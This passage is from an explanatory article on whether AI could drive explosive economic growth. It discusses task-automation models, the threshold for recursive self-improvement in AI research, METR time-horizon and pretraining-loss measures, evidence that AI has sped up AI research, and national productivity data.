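| If machines eventually do every task | Explosive, but not for at least 75 years | Infinite income shortly before 2060 |

In the slower scenario, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth rises at first but eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which workers improve. For the next 75 years, however, income follows almost the same path whether or not machines will eventually do every task, so decades of data would not show whether explosive growth was coming.

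The forecasts depend on some very uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past. If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of the gap between machines' and workers' rates of improvement falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The slower scenario also assumes that AI will continue the pattern of the past 70 years, and people who expect explosive growth dispute that assumption.

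Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after one of Jones's talks, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Its author expects automation to happen sooner than Jones assumes. The post puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040. That figure is higher than the one in the March draft and probably comes from a newer draft. Jones argues that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

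Other economists have estimated AI's effect on growth over the next decade without modelling this loop. According to Jones and Tonetti, Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his data choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, AI would raise TFP by at most 1% on the first estimate and about 7% on the second. Both estimates date from 2024, when AI systems could do much less than they can now.

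Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They think governments could delay it but probably not prevent it, since countries that held back would give up enormous gains. They cite England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took workers and machinery abroad anyway, and England had repealed the restrictions by the 1840s.

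### Where AI enters the idea production function

Whether projected growth accelerates depends partly on how economists model AI's role in research. Almeida and colleagues compare three models, in which AI makes each researcher more productive, increases the effective number of researchers, or helps people build on existing knowledge. In the first, growth becomes explosive only if the population also grows. In the second, growth can explode, stay constant or collapse, depending on how hard new ideas are to find. In the third, long-run growth can be either fully endogenous or semi-endogenous.

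They simulated these models with US data and concluded that an explosion would require unlikely combinations of parameters. But they set aside artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, as science fiction. Their results therefore do not show what would happen if such AI existed, which is the case in which Erdil and Besiroglu expect explosive growth.

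*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies similar equations to AI research. It measures technology by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train an equally capable model. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and those systems then help find further improvements.

The condition for acceleration is again simple. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency raises total research effort by m%, because the AI systems that do some of the research have improved. The flow of new improvements is then proportional to efficiency raised to the power λm + φ. If this power exceeds 1, progress accelerates without any additional people or computing power. For φ below 1, that is the same as

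r · m > 1

In AI research, r seems to be much higher than in the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, or rises tenfold if all stages of training are included. The leading companies' staff has doubled or tripled each year, and the number of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold. If research effort triples each year, r is 1 when efficiency also triples and about 2 when it rises tenfold. For progress to sustain itself, each 1% gain in efficiency would then have to raise research effort by 1% or 0.5%, respectively.

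They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, which is below the threshold but rising. They stress how rough both numbers are.

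Computing power could limit the loop even if AI systems become excellent researchers. By one estimate, OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If researchers have to test their ideas in large experiments, more ideas may just mean a longer queue for chips. Higher revenue can pay for more chips, but building them and supplying the electricity takes time.

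Progress can also come in spurts. Suppose training a model requires two steps that each take half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, the total would only halve. Efficiency would rise quickly and then stop improving until researchers found a better way to do the other step.

### Measures of AI progress in late 2026

Recent measurements show rapid progress, but its shape depends on the measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

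Another measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts unseen text before later stages of training. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

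| Measure | Recent change | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Doubles every 3.6 months | Exponential growth |
| Cost of a given test score | Falls about 13-fold a year | Exponential decline |
| Pretraining loss | Falls by 0.022 a year, then by 0.156 | Two straight lines |

The cost estimate is from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, which Epoch AI published in September 2026. These patterns can all describe the same progress. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so when loss falls steadily by 0.156 a year, perplexity falls by 14% a year. Loss cannot fall below zero, so its straight line has to end, whereas a time horizon has no upper limit. A score on a capability index can rise by the same number of points each year while the time horizon doubles every few months. None of these scales measures how much more a model can add to economic output.

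The measures also cover different parts of training. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss does not include the gains from this stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, so loss alone would suggest almost no progress between them.

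In 2026, OpenAI's loss seems to have broken its trend while two broad capability indices did not break theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note that tentatively explains the gap by differences in how much models benefit from writing longer answers.

The sudden fall in loss may also exaggerate how much research has sped up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, the average pace over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the slope since February. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code was also small, but doubts that this explains the break.

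Success on tests does not translate directly into useful work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI systems and found none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from test scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is not surprising, because real projects involve unclear goals and results that are hard to check. A tenfold longer time horizon may therefore raise research output far less than tenfold.

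### Whether AI has sped up AI research

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the capabilities of Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

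Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. However, Anthropic has publicly reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because writing code is only part of research, and because the added code includes a lot that nobody would have bothered to write before.

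Given the timing, the speedups could instead have come from training models by reinforcement learning to reason at length. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, points out that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained this way. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, so it may have benefited from the same method after a delay. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the earlier date, since progress sped up around 2024 on three of its four measures. If this explanation is right, each company had one large gain, and there is less reason to expect another.

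Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI has sped up research. Progress roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in computing power. He says this contradicts only the view that a shortage of computing power prevents any acceleration, since computing power could still become the limit when AI systems do much more of the work. He thinks automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if the feedback loop between better AI and faster research were too weak to keep progress accelerating.

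A doubling in speed does not show that r · m exceeds 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold and finds that progress can be rapid without being self-sustaining. A loop can also pass the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration. To tell whether a loop has passed it, researchers would have to measure how much each new model speeds up work on the next one.

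### Whether it shows in national productivity

National productivity figures do not yet show a clear effect from AI. Growth in output per hour began rising from 1.5% to 2.5% a year in early 2023, according to the San Francisco Fed, before OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and well before Anthropic's did in late 2025. AI may have contributed to the later part of the rise, but productivity grew even faster between 1996 and 2004, without comparable AI.

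A moderate effect would be hard to detect so soon. Random shocks move US TFP growth by about 1.2 percentage points a year, so a three-year average can easily be 0.7 points too high or too low. That is as large as the whole effect Aghion and Bunel expect from AI. But Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario starts with growth of 4.2% a year, which would already stand out.

Faster AI research may also be slow to affect the rest of the economy, or may affect only part of it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise output. AI systems learn most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. They could therefore get better at improving algorithms much faster than they get better at nursing, construction or management. In that case, AI research would accelerate while GDP growth hardly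 changed.
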